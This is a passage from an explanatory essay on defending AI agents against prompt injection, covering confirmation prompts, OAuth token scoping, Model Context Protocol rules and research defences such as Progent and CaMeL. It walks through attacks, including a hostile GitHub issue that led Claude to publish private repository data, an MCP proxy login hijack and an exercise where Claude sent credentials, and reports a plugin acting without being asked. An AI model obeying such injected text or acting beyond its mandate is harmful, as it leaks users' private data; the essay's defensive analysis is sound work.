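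Zapier responded by adding a confirmation step on its own side. Rehberger stressed that the step had to be authenticated, because otherwise ChatGPT could have approved its own request.

OpenAI also moved towards confirmation. When it let developers connect its models to their own functions that June, it advised them, in an announcement Willison quotes, to ask users before actions with "real-world impact", such as sending an email. It also announced that its plugin store would reject plugins that acted without asking. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* found little sign of enforcement. Of 445 approved plugins, 51 used OAuth, which suggested that they acted on a user's behalf, and several of the few that Rehberger sampled were vulnerable. One, Chat with Code, could make a user's private code repositories public after ChatGPT read a hostile page.

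OpenAI removed that plugin after what seems to have been an accident. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had created a GitHub issue without being told to. The plugin's documentation, copied in the software index Ecosyste.ms, says OpenAI removed it for being "too autonomous", and that the plugin would need explicit confirmation before posting or deleting anything.

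OpenAI thus treated the missing prompt as the fault, as OWASP does in its example of a tool that deletes documents without asking. The planned update covered only posting and deleting, but Rehberger had warned that read operations were dangerous too, since ChatGPT had several ways to pass on what it read. The same gap exists wherever a developer requires confirmation only for changes. Anna's letters are at risk as soon as the assistant can read them and can then do anything that sends their contents outside.

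### Whether people read the prompts

Older research gives some reason for doubt. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) reports an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions before installation. In both groups, 17% of participants paid attention to the list, and only 3% of those surveyed could answer all three questions about what permissions meant.

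Browser warnings did better, though unevenly. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to real Firefox and Chrome users. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, about a quarter of Chrome's, and 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about faulty site certificates. People don't ignore every warning, and their response depends a great deal on which one they see.

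For agents, most of the published data comes from Anthropic. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because an attentive user would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all of them were harmless.

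The second article reports an experiment that is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of testers refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more earlier prompts.

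The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. None of their own files were at stake, so they may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It also has an interest in agents that run without interruptions. But even if real users caught three times as many of the dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

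Many users also turn the prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed permission checks altogether. In an earlier Anthropic study, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let everything run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

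Experienced users did interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. Watching may suit programming, where a developer can often undo a bad edit. It would not help Anna, because she can't recall an email once the assistant has sent it.

### A year of prompts

We can use these figures to roughly estimate how much prompts help against a rare attack. We assume a developer uses a coding agent for four hours a day, five days a week, which matches the average of 20 hours a week that Anthropic reports for Claude Code. We also assume she sees 15 prompts an hour. That rate is our guess, but it gives 60 prompts a day, which fits Anthropic's estimate of dozens or hundreds. Over 250 working days she sees 15,000 prompts, and we assume exactly one is for a harmful action.

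At an approval rate of 97%, she refuses about 450 requests in the year, nearly all of them harmless. If her refusals were unrelated to danger, she would have a 3% chance of refusing the harmful one. If she performs like Anthropic's testers, she has about a 17% chance of refusing it early in a session and a 5% chance after 50 other requests.

She could read every prompt properly. At ten seconds each, that would take ten minutes a day, or about 42 hours a year, to stop a single harmful request. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm, but she cannot know in advance that the year will contain a harmful request, and by the time one appears, approving without reading will have been the right choice thousands of times in a row.

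Asking the user for confirmation less often can improve her odds of catching a harmful action. Claude Code's sandbox limits the files and network addresses that the agent's commands can reach, and lets the agent work within those limits without asking. Anthropic found that this removed 84% of confirmation prompts in its internal use.

| | Without a sandbox | With a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per day | 60 | about 10 |
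| Prompts per year | 15,000 | 2,400 |
| Time to read them all, at ten seconds each | 42 hours | 7 hours |
| Chance of refusing the harmful request | 17% early in a session, 5% late | 17%, if she stays as alert as early in a session |

Under these assumptions, she would still approve the harmful request about five times in six. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts. Cutting the number of prompts helps mainly because people can then realistically read them all.

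### Fewer prompts, for acts that can't be undone

Supporters of confirmation prompts can reply that these results concern bad prompts, which are frequent, technical and mostly about routine steps. Users might pay more attention to a prompt that appeared a few times a day, only before an irreversible action, and described that action in plain words.

Anthropic's data offers some support. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, and someone who argues about a program's design could still overlook a dangerous step in it.

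The person's expertise also matters. Anthropic considered command-by-command approval workable for Claude Code because most of its users are developers who can read shell commands. It chose fixed boundaries for Claude Cowork, a product for general office work, because it thought non-technical workers shouldn't have to judge such commands. Mail is easier to judge, since Anna needs no training to understand that her assistant wants to send fourteen of her lawyer's letters to an address she has never seen. She might therefore do much better than the testers, although we can't tell from their experiment how much better.

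Assistant B should read and summarize without asking, but show Anna the address and full text before sending anything. If she sends five replies a day through the assistant, she sees five prompts. Assistant C would prompt her more often, and if she is on a plane she can't answer at all. The developer then has to choose between delaying her mail and relying on an automatic check. A third option, which OpenAI already uses for some sensitive actions, is refusal: ChatGPT may refuse them outright instead of asking.

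According to The Decoder, Anthropic also argues that regulators shouldn't require manual approval of every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic's experiment supports that view for coding agents, but it doesn't support removing a prompt before a rare, irreversible action when the only alternative is no check at all.

### Whether a missing prompt is reportable

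A researcher has the strongest case when a product promises a prompt and then acts without it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of this kind about Claude Code. When a developer opens a project, Claude Code asks whether she trusts the folder. But it read the project's settings before asking, and in the most direct case those settings could contain a command that ran immediately. Anthropic treated all three as vulnerabilities and fixed them by waiting for the answer before processing the project's settings, without having to reduce what Claude Code was allowed to do.

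The trust question in that case was an explicit security policy of the kind the CVE definition mentions, and the command violated it. Assistant C has no such policy, because its developer advertises that it sends mail unattended. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from how capable an agent is. The developer is therefore responsible for leaving out the prompt, but can also defend the omission as a feature.

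A researcher who reports a missing prompt under CWE-356 therefore has a better case if she can cite something that called for one, as OpenAI's store rule did for Chat with Code. The Model Context Protocol's recommendation is weaker support, since an application may ignore it. If the product has a confirmation setting that is off by default, the researcher can also argue that the default is insecure.

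If the user approved a confirmation prompt for a hijacked action, the record counts against her. *Otto Support*, security firm Bishop Fox's account of confused deputy attacks, points out that every log entry for a hijacked action already carries the user's name. Anthropic also warns that after a successful injection the log shows only an authorised call. Clicking "allow" adds apparent proof that she wanted the action. OpenAI tells users to review the app, account and proposed action before approving, so a vendor can blame the user for approving the action.

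If the prompt showed Anna the stranger's address and the text of the letters, her approval is good evidence that she accepted the risk, or at least had a fair chance to refuse it. If it showed only the name of the sending tool, she approved an email without learning who would receive it or what it contained. In that case, a report can name the incomplete prompt as the flaw, and the developer can fix it by showing the recipient and the text.

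Even a complete confirmation prompt can't correct a user's false belief. In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher posing as a colleague persuaded an employee to paste a set of instructions into Claude Code. The instructions mixed ordinary setup steps with one to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. The employee had started the task himself, so he would have sincerely said yes if asked whether he wanted it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the files and network addresses the agent could reach would have stopped the attack.

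## Scoped tokens and narrower tools as a fix

Unlike a confirmation prompt, a limit on the agent's access works regardless of what the user believes. Developers can set the limit in the token, which controls what a service will accept, or in the tools, which control what the model can request.

### How OAuth limits a token

OAuth is the standard behind the consent screen that Anna saw. Before OAuth, someone who wanted an online printing service to fetch her photos had to give the service her password. Hardt (2012), in *OAuth 2.0*, notes that the service could then reach far more than the photos, and that she could revoke its access only by changing her password, which cut off every other application that used it. Under OAuth, she logs in to an authorization server that the photo site trusts, and she approves the request there. The server then issues the printing service a token with its own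 scope and lifetime.

When the token expires, the application can use a second credential, called a refresh token, to get a new one. Hardt's specification lets the new token have a narrower scope than the user approved. An application with approval to read and send mail can therefore request a read-only token whenever it only needs to read.

A scope usually describes a kind of access but not where the token is valid. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, adds a parameter that lets an application name the service it wants to use. The authorization server should then restrict the token to that service, which is known as the token's audience. In the paper's example, a user approves access to her calendar and her contacts. The application requests a token for the calendar service and gets one that covers only the calendar and lasts an hour. If someone breaks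 into the calendar service, they can't use the token to read her contacts. A single token for both services would give each service all the scopes, and either service could use it to access the other.

The refresh token in that example still covers everything the user approved. The narrow token protects her from a dishonest service or a thief, but the application can always get a token for the other permissions. If it does so whenever the model calls a tool, an attacker who controls the model can use those permissions too.

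A short token lifetime also mainly protects against theft. Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* describes a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for AI services. The attackers collected credentials affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities, and Hartman blames keeping long-lived credentials in one place. Tokens that expired after a minute would have been nearly useless to those thieves. But the stranger who writes to Anna doesn't need to steal a token, because her assistant can forward the letters within seconds of reading his email, while its own token is still valid.

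### Acting as the user or through a shared account

A tool can log in to a service through a shared account that reaches every user's data, as Quarkslab's medical assistant did, or it can act as the user, as OWASP recommends. If it acts as the user, a patient can reach only their own records, even if the developer forgets an access check.

A request often passes through several services before it reaches the data. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies how a service can trade the token it received for a new one that suits the next service. In its first example, the new token lasts 60 seconds. The exchange can be either impersonation or delegation. In impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, so the next service can't tell that anyone else is involved. In delegation, the token identifies the user and has an "act" field that identifies the program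 acting on her behalf. Anna's token would then list Anna as the subject and the mail assistant as the actor.

With such a token, the mail service could restrict the assistant more than Anna, for example by letting only Anna write to people outside her address book. Its log would also record that the assistant sent the letters, which would address Bishop Fox's complaint that hijacked actions appear under the user's name alone. But authorization servers don't have to issue these tokens. In the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) finds that existing specifications still lack a consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user.

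If one agent passes work to another, the token can list both, with the earlier actor nested inside the later one. But Jones and colleagues don't allow services to consider earlier actors when deciding whether to grant access. If a mail-reading agent passes a payment request to a finance agent, the payment service can see in the token that the mail-reading agent was involved, but it may not refuse the payment for that reason.

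The stranger doesn't appear in any of these tokens, because he never logged in and the assistant never acted under his authority. SC Media's *After the identity fix*, a commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, gives a similar example. A user asks an agent to summarize a PDF, and hidden text in the file makes it change a customer's email address and trigger a password reset. Every credential is narrow and short-lived, and the record of who delegated what to whom is complete. Kale argues that these controls establish who is making a request, but not whether anyone asked for it.

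### The Model Context Protocol's rules

The Model Context Protocol uses the term "confused deputy" for a different problem. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a flaw in proxy servers, which connect many applications to an outside service such as a calendar. The proxy uses one fixed identity with the calendar service, whichever application is asking. The attack works as follows:

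1. Anna connects a legitimate application through the proxy. The calendar service asks for her consent and saves a cookie in her browser to remember that she approved the proxy.
2. The attacker registers his own application with the proxy and gives his own web address as the place to send login codes.
3. He sends Anna a link that starts a login for his application, and she clicks it.
4. The calendar service recognises the proxy's identity and the cookie, so it skips the consent screen.
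5. The proxy sends a login code to the attacker's address. He exchanges the code for a token and can then use the calendar as Anna.

Anna consented to give the proxy access, but not the attacker, and the calendar service can't distinguish the attacker's application from hers. A narrower scope wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker would still get whatever access the proxy had.

This is a conventional flaw with a conventional fix. No language model takes part, so nobody has to judge whether text is hostile. The proxy must keep a list of the applications each user has approved and check it before contacting the outside service. A researcher can specify this check exactly because the proxy can identify which application made the request. The proxy's consent page must also name the application, the scopes and the address that will receive the login code. The July 2026 version of the protocol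 deprecates the form of registration the attacker uses, but the attack still works on proxies that support that form.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also bans "token passthrough", in which a tool server forwards the token it received to another service. The second service may wrongly treat the token as already checked by the server, and its logs may attribute the request to the wrong party. A server must therefore reject any token issued for a different service and use a separate token for its own requests to other services. Both rules concern the token's audience, so they don't affect what a model does with a token valid for the right server.

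The rules on scope matter more for an agent like Anna's. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server should tell an application which scopes its request needs, and the application should ask for only those. If the server doesn't specify any, the application requests every scope on the server's published list, which is meant to contain only what basic use requires. But the protocol's guidance says a common mistake is to publish every scope the server has, and each new application then requests them all by default.

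When an application later needs more access, the server returns an error naming the missing scope, and the application should then ask the user to approve it. The new request should include the scopes the application already had, so that they aren't lost. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, this procedure suits long tasks that need additional privileges as new information arrives. But permissions accumulate, because the procedure has no step for giving a scope back once the task is done.

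The protocol's argument for minimal scopes is mostly about stolen tokens. In its example, an attacker finds a broad token in a leaked log and uses it to reach unrelated files and databases. The rules are also optional, and tool servers that run on the user's computer are supposed to take credentials from the local environment instead of following them. The rules therefore don't help a developer who pastes a broad token into a settings file.

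### The GitHub case

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Its official tool server lets an agent read and change a user's repositories through the Model Context Protocol. In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs showed how a stranger could use the server to obtain private data.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers posted one that praised the project, lamented that its author wasn't better known, and asked for a chapter about the author in the project's README file, based on the README files in all of the author's repositories. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reported that the issue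 also said the author didn't care about privacy.

The account's user then asked Claude 4 Opus, in the Claude Desktop application, to look at the open issues. The model read the hostile issue and the private repositories, then opened a pull request (a proposed change) in the public repository. The pull request, which anyone could read, named private repositories and gave the user's salary and plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observed that many users choose "always allow" and stop watching. Willison (2025), in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, identified the attack as a case of his lethal trifecta, since GitHub's server provided the private data, the text from strangers and the way to publish.

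Invariant Labs called this a critical vulnerability affecting GitHub's server, but wrote that the server's code had no flaw and that the problem was "a fundamental architectural issue" that GitHub couldn't fix alone. It didn't expect better-trained models to solve it either. Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also found no bug in the server and explained that the agent could reach the private repositories because the server works on the user's account.

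The researchers mainly recommended limiting agents to the repositories they need, which makes the permissions sound like the flaw. But they considered ordinary token permissions too rigid and proposed a rule that an agent may use only one repository per session. Software between the agent and GitHub's server would compare each call with the earlier ones and block any that named a different repository. The token would stay as broad as before, but the software would add a missing check. The rule would have stopped the demonstrated attack without anyone having to recognise the hostile issue. It would also stop legitimate work that spans two repositories, such as updating an application after changing a library it uses. The company also recommended continuous monitoring, and it sold products for both purposes.

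GitHub doesn't seem to have replied publicly. Arora, in *Exfil through an approved tool*, found no CVE number and no response from the company, and noted that a user's report reproducing the attack in August 2025 went stale without an official answer. GitHub did add several protections to the server over the following months:

- **Scanning for secrets.** In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that the server would check tool calls involving public repositories for credentials. A salary isn't a credential, so this wouldn't have stopped the demonstration.
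- **Removing hidden text.** In December, GitHub (2025) announced that the server now strips invisible characters and similar tricks from issues by default. The hostile issue was in plain sight.
- **Lockdown mode.** The same announcement introduced an optional setting that hides content in public repositories from people without the right to change the code. This would have stopped the attack, because the model would never have seen the issue.
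- **Hiding tools.** In January 2026, GitHub (2026) described how the server hides tools that an older type of token doesn't have the scopes to use. A broad token still shows nearly everything.

Lockdown mode is the most effective of these against the demonstration, but it filters text by author and doesn't change the agent's permissions. It also hides the public's bug reports from the agent, and a maintainer often wants the agent to read those. DevClass called an early proposal for such a filter interesting but crude for that reason.

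Lockdown mode later turned out to have its own flaw. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), when several people used the same server, it ran the lockdown queries for all of them with the first user's credentials. This is a confused deputy in the classical sense, and it received a CVE number and a medium severity score of 6.0. The underlying problem also recurred in another product. mcp.directory's *GitLost* reports that in July 2026 Noma Security used a public issue to make GitHub's Agentic Workflows leak the contents of private repositories.

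### One repository instead of forty

To illustrate the benefit of a narrower token, suppose a developer has 40 repositories, 5 public and 35 private. One of GitHub's broad scopes, "repo", grants "full control of private repositories", according to a copy of the server's source code on Glama. We assume her token can read and change all 40.

To leak data within GitHub, the agent needs a private repository it can read and a public one it can write to. We can count each such pair as one route for a leak.

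| What the token covers | Repositories it can change | Private repositories it can read | Routes for a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 40 | 35 | 35 × 5 = 175 |
| One public repository | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One public and one private | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All 40, read-only | 0 | 35 | 0 within GitHub |

Limiting the token to the public repository the developer asked about removes all 175 routes. A hostile issue can still make the agent propose a harmful change to the game, but the agent can't reveal the developer's salary unless it is already in the conversation.

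In the third row, the number of routes falls by more than 99%, but the attack is no less likely to succeed, because the attacker needs only one route. The attacker gets one private repository instead of 35, which is little improvement for the developer if that repository holds the company's main product.

A read-only token stops the agent from leaking data anywhere within GitHub, but the agent could still send the data out through another tool with web access. The token also prevents the agent from fixing any of the issues it reads.

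Someone also has to choose the repository beforehand. A developer who works on six projects a day needs six tokens or a quick way to switch between them, and one broad token is far more convenient. If she uses the agent for all 40 of her repositories, its broad access is task excess, which a token issued once at installation can't remove.

### What scopes can't express

The developer can limit a token to a single repository only because GitHub supports it. Many services don't offer scopes that narrow. Gmail's read-only scope, for example, covers the whole mailbox.

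Restricting recipients is harder still. A token's audience limits which service will accept the token, in this case Anna's mail service. The stranger's address is part of the message that the assistant asks the service to send, and none of Gmail's scopes limits it. A scope that allows sending mail only within the company is possible, but the mail service would have to offer it. Even then, it would suit a corporate assistant better than one for a lawyer's client, who writes to outsiders all the time.

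Scopes also apply to one service at a time, while a leak often involves two. Suppose the user of assistant A also connects it to her calendar. The assistant now holds one token that can only read mail and another that can only create events. In his email, the stranger tells the assistant to create an event, paste her lawyer's letters into the description and add the stranger as a guest. The calendar service then sends the stranger an invitation containing the letters. An auditor who checked either token alone would find no fault with it, because each is as narrow as its job permits.

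Hartman makes this point about agents that collect credentials for services such as a cloud provider, an email system and a code repository. Each credential may satisfy least privilege, but together they give the agent more reach than any ordinary service account. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) describes the same accumulation in the Model Context Protocol, where an application that connects to several servers offers all their tools to the model at once. Text from one server can then trigger a tool on any other. The number of possible routes for leaking private data grows faster than the number of tokens. If each service can both supply private data and send data out, two services create four routes and ten create a hundred.

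### Assistants A, B and C with better tokens

A read-only token cures assistant A, which only summarizes mail, as long as nobody connects it to another service that can send data out.

Assistant B needs the sending scope only for some requests. Under the Model Context Protocol's rules, it could start with permission to read and ask Anna for the sending scope when it first needs it. If the stranger's email triggers that request during a summary, Anna sees an unexpected consent screen and has a fair chance of refusing. But once she has approved the scope for a genuine reply, the application keeps it, so the next day's summary runs with permission to send and without a consent screen to alert her.

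Scoping therefore helps B only if the application gets a new token for each task and discards it afterwards. Hartman proposes a "credential broker" for this. The agent holds no lasting credentials and tells the broker what it needs for each action. If the request fits the company's policy and the agent's usual behaviour, the broker issues a narrow token. In his example, an agent that monitors a company's cloud systems gets 60 seconds of read-only access to performance data. Someone who hijacks the agent then can't reach the database or the company's chat system, because the agent has no credentials for those yet.

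But the hijacked agent can still request them. Sending alerts over the chat system is part of its job, so there is no obvious reason for the broker to refuse. The same goes for assistant B, which sends mail on most days. The broker would need a way to determine, without relying on the model, that Anna's present request is for a summary. Hartman's design requires human approval for riskier actions, which would protect Anna if the broker classed sending mail as risky and she read the approval request carefully.

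Per-task tokens don't fix assistant C. Anna asked it to read and answer her mail, so even a perfectly fitted token must allow both. Fixing C depends on deciding whether an operation that a particular prompt triggered should have access to a particular resource, and Semgrep notes that OAuth can't decide this.

### Narrower tools

Developers can apply the same idea to the functions they give the model. An agent that has to save its reports as files only needs a tool that takes a file name and some text and does nothing but write the file. Giving the agent a shell, a tool that runs any command on the computer, is the quickest solution, but it also lets the agent delete files, install programs and send data over the internet.

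Hardy's compiler shows why that tool may still be too broad. If the model can supply any file name, an attacker can have the model overwrite a billing file. The developer should also confine the tool to one folder, or have the application choose the name so that the model supplies only the text.

Quarkslab offers this kind of solution as an alternative to checking the patient's number. In the shorter version of its fix, the tool has no input for a patient number. It takes the patient's identity from the login session and fetches that person's records, so hidden text can't make the model request another patient's history, however persuasive it is. For tools where the right value is always known, removing the input is more reliable than checking it, because a developer could forget the check or get it wrong.

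Narrow tools can also make up for coarse scopes. Gmail doesn't offer a token for only this morning's messages, but a developer can write a tool that fetches only those. Assistant B's developer could replace the tool that sends a message to any address with one that saves a draft, and let Anna send it herself. For assistant C, a tool that can only reply to an existing message would keep the model from choosing an address, but the stranger could still get a reply.

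However, the token behind a narrower tool keeps its full scope, and an agent that also has a shell may be able to read the token from a settings file and contact the service directly.

Users of GitHub's server who needed only to read files and pull requests used to have to load two groups of tools, 27 in all. Since December 2025, they have been able to load just the two tools they need. With only those two, the agent in Invariant Labs' demonstration could have read the private repositories but couldn't have opened the pull request that exposed them. GitHub introduced the option mainly to save space in the model's prompt, and found that loading between three and ten popular tools instead of the default groups cut the space taken up by tools by roughly 60 to 90%. Users who load fewer tools to save space also get a safer agent, but only if they drop the tools that can send data out.

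## Permissions that depend on the task and on the source of the data

The token grants the same permissions whether Anna wants a summary or wants replies sent. The application can tell these tasks apart because it receives her request before the model reads any mail. Several research groups have built systems that use the request to work out which tool calls it should need and block all others, even if the token allows them. This suits assistant B, which needs different permissions for different requests. Assistant C needs the same authority that the stranger wants to misuse, so protecting it also requires a record of where each piece of data came from.

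### A policy for each request

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose policies are lists of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and can set conditions on its inputs. Ordinary code compares every tool call with the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. The model then receives an error message and can carry on with the rest of the task.

For Anna's summary, the policy might contain only two rules:

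- Allow the search tool if the date is today.
- Allow the reading tool if the message arrived today.

If the model obeys the stranger and tries to forward her letters, the call fails because no rule allows sending. The model also can't access the lawyer's older letters. Anna's token still allows sending, but the model can use it only through tools that the policy controls.

Rules can also restrict how the agent uses a tool it needs. In an example from *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), a user asks an agent to share a document. The policy allows this but doesn't let the agent give anyone edit access, make the document public or share it with someone else.

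A policy of this kind estimates N(t), the permissions that one task needs. The attacker still has some task excess to exploit if the policy allows too much, and the agent can't finish the task if it allows too little.

Nobody could write such a policy by hand for every request, so Shi and colleagues have a language model write it. The model receives the user's request and the list of tools, but no outside data. A company can add permanent rules that take priority over the model's.

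Some tasks require permissions that can't be identified until the agent has started. In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent mail and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model that writes the policy proposes adding permissions to read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes allowing posts to that name only.

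Progent treats a policy change as a narrowing if the new policy allows only tool calls that the old one allowed, and as an expansion if it allows any call that the old one didn't. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, compares the two policies. Narrowings take effect automatically, while expansions need approval, so the agent's permissions can't grow unnoticed.

This protects the user if an attacker fools the model into proposing a bad change. One email in the example contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the model responds by adding the sending tool to the policy, the solver reports an expansion, however persuasive the email was. But the solver can't distinguish a harmful expansion from a necessary one, and here both originate in an email. Someone has to decide whether to allow the expansion, and that decision has all the weaknesses of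 confirmation prompts, although only 6% of the changes in Shi and colleagues' tests were expansions.

The first policy has less protection, because Progent accepts it without review by default. If the model mistakenly includes the sending tool in the policy for a summary, the stranger's attack does not require expanding the policy. *ClawGuard* (2026) tells the policy-writing model to hold an action for the user's approval when it is unclear whether the task needs that action.

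### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in office work, Slack, travel and banking, with hostile instructions planted in the data that the agent reads. Without a policy, attacks on Shi and colleagues' GPT-4o agent succeeded 39.9% of the time. With Progent, the rate was 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In that test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of the policy to simulate a careless user. The first policy, with no later changes, reduced the rate to 2.5%, and careful human review reduced it to zero.

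On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the two kinds of tool apart without knowing which tools to trust.

Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, found a larger downside. In his system, a model writes a plan once per request, listing the tools, some of their inputs and sometimes their order. He replayed logs of an older GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo and checked which calls the system would have stopped. Attack success fell from 45.7% to 3.3%, but the system also flagged at least one call in 40% of harmless tasks, partly because the plan left out a necessary tool in at least 15% of those tasks.

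A less strict version ignores the order of the steps and lets the agent read the user's own data freely, because reading a mailbox does no harm until the agent sends or changes something. It blocked calls in 8.8% of harmless tasks and flagged unexpected inputs in about another 17%. Attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time, but that figure assumes that flagged calls, like blocked ones, don't run, so getting that level of protection would mean interrupting about a quarter of harmless tasks.

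Fetching web pages was the only kind of reading Shavit kept under control, because an agent can put private data in the address it requests. When he also exempted web pages from the stricter version, attack success rose from 2.0% to 5.8%.

In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) compared several other defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. One of these, IPIGuard, restricts an agent to tool calls it planned in advance, as Shavit explains. Another, DRIFT, relies on a policy that a model writes, but Shi and colleagues note that DRIFT has no equivalent of their solver. Ma and Schmid's own design, SecureClaw, gives the model a short summary and a reference number in place of private data. A separate program then carries out only the exact action that a policy engine approved.

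| Defence | Successful attacks, of 629 | Harmless tasks completed, of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 198 | 68 |
| IPIGuard | 96 | 63 |
| DRIFT | 15 | 58 |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 59 |

DRIFT and SecureClaw stopped most of the attacks, but the agent completed ten fewer tasks with DRIFT and nine fewer with SecureClaw.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) shows that enforcing a policy is much easier than writing one. Its agents hold capabilities in Hardy's sense, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces them. Under attack, the model tried 2,095 calls to functions for which it held no capability, and the kernel refused all of them. But the list of functions for each task came from AgentDojo's own reference solutions, and a developer has no reference solution for Anna's next request.

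The measured benefit also depends on the age of the model. The fall from 45.7% to 3.3% was measured on an agent that few developers would choose now. When Shavit tried the same attack on a newer model, GPT-5.2, with no defence, it succeeded in none of 20 runs, so his system had nothing to prevent. That was a small test with one standard attack, and an attacker who adapts to the model may do better.

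Even a perfect policy can't protect assistant C, because Anna's task allows ordinary replies, and such a reply can give the stranger everyone else's mail. Shi and colleagues accept this limit and exclude attacks that need only the permissions required by the task.

### Privileges that drop with the source

David C passes on a rule that would restrict C much more: a model that reads someone's text drops to that person's privileges. Under this rule, C couldn't send any reply after reading messages from twelve people, because none of them may send mail from Anna's account.

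C can still do part of its job if the developer divides the work. The application could start a fresh model for each message, show it only that message and Anna's general instructions, and give it no tools. The model would return the text of a reply, and ordinary code would send it to whoever wrote the message. The stranger could then influence only the reply to himself, and the model writing that reply would have seen nobody else's mail.

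The design separates two authorities, much as Hardy's compiler should have done. The stranger's email shapes the text of the reply, while Anna's request determines whether to send it and to whom. But a model that sees only one message can't answer "Are you free on Thursday?", because it also needs Anna's calendar. Many replies worth delegating require such private information.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

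*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, presents CaMeL, which lets an agent combine private and untrusted data under supervision. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models. The privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted content, while the quarantined model reads that content but has no tools.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

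1. The privileged model reads only the request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. The program fetches the email and gives it to the quarantined model, which has to return something in the form of an email address. The privileged model never sees the email or the answer.
3. The interpreter, the software that runs the program, labels the address as coming from the email, and so as untrusted. Labels can also record who may read a value.
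4. Before the program sends anything, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask her to approve it.

The email can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing the program before the email was opened, but the email can still supply a false address. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that Willison's original proposal had no defence against this, and they added the labels and the final check to solve it.

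*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally states the limit of a fixed plan: hostile text cannot add a call, but it can corrupt an answer that the plan then uses. In the paper's example of an agent without labels, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, and the plan sends that reply.

For assistant C, the program might go through the morning's messages, have the quarantined model write a reply to each using Anna's calendar and older mail, and send each reply to the original message's sender. Instructions in the stranger's email could cause the quarantined model to paste in the lawyer's letters. The reply would then carry the labels of everything the quarantined model had read to write it, including letters that only Anna and her lawyer may read. *Flowsh* (2026) states the usual rule that data may leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The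 stranger isn't allowed to read the letters, so the interpreter blocks the reply without anyone having to judge whether his email was hostile.

The same rule would stop a harmless reply, because even if the quarantined model read the letters only to confirm a date, its answer would still carry their labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists this as an open problem, because a model processes its prompt as one stream that mixes several sources. *Flowsh* also describes a looser rule, under which data may go to someone not cleared to read it if no untrusted source influenced the release. That would let Anna forward a letter to a new accountant. It wouldn't help C, since an outsider's email influences every reply that C writes.

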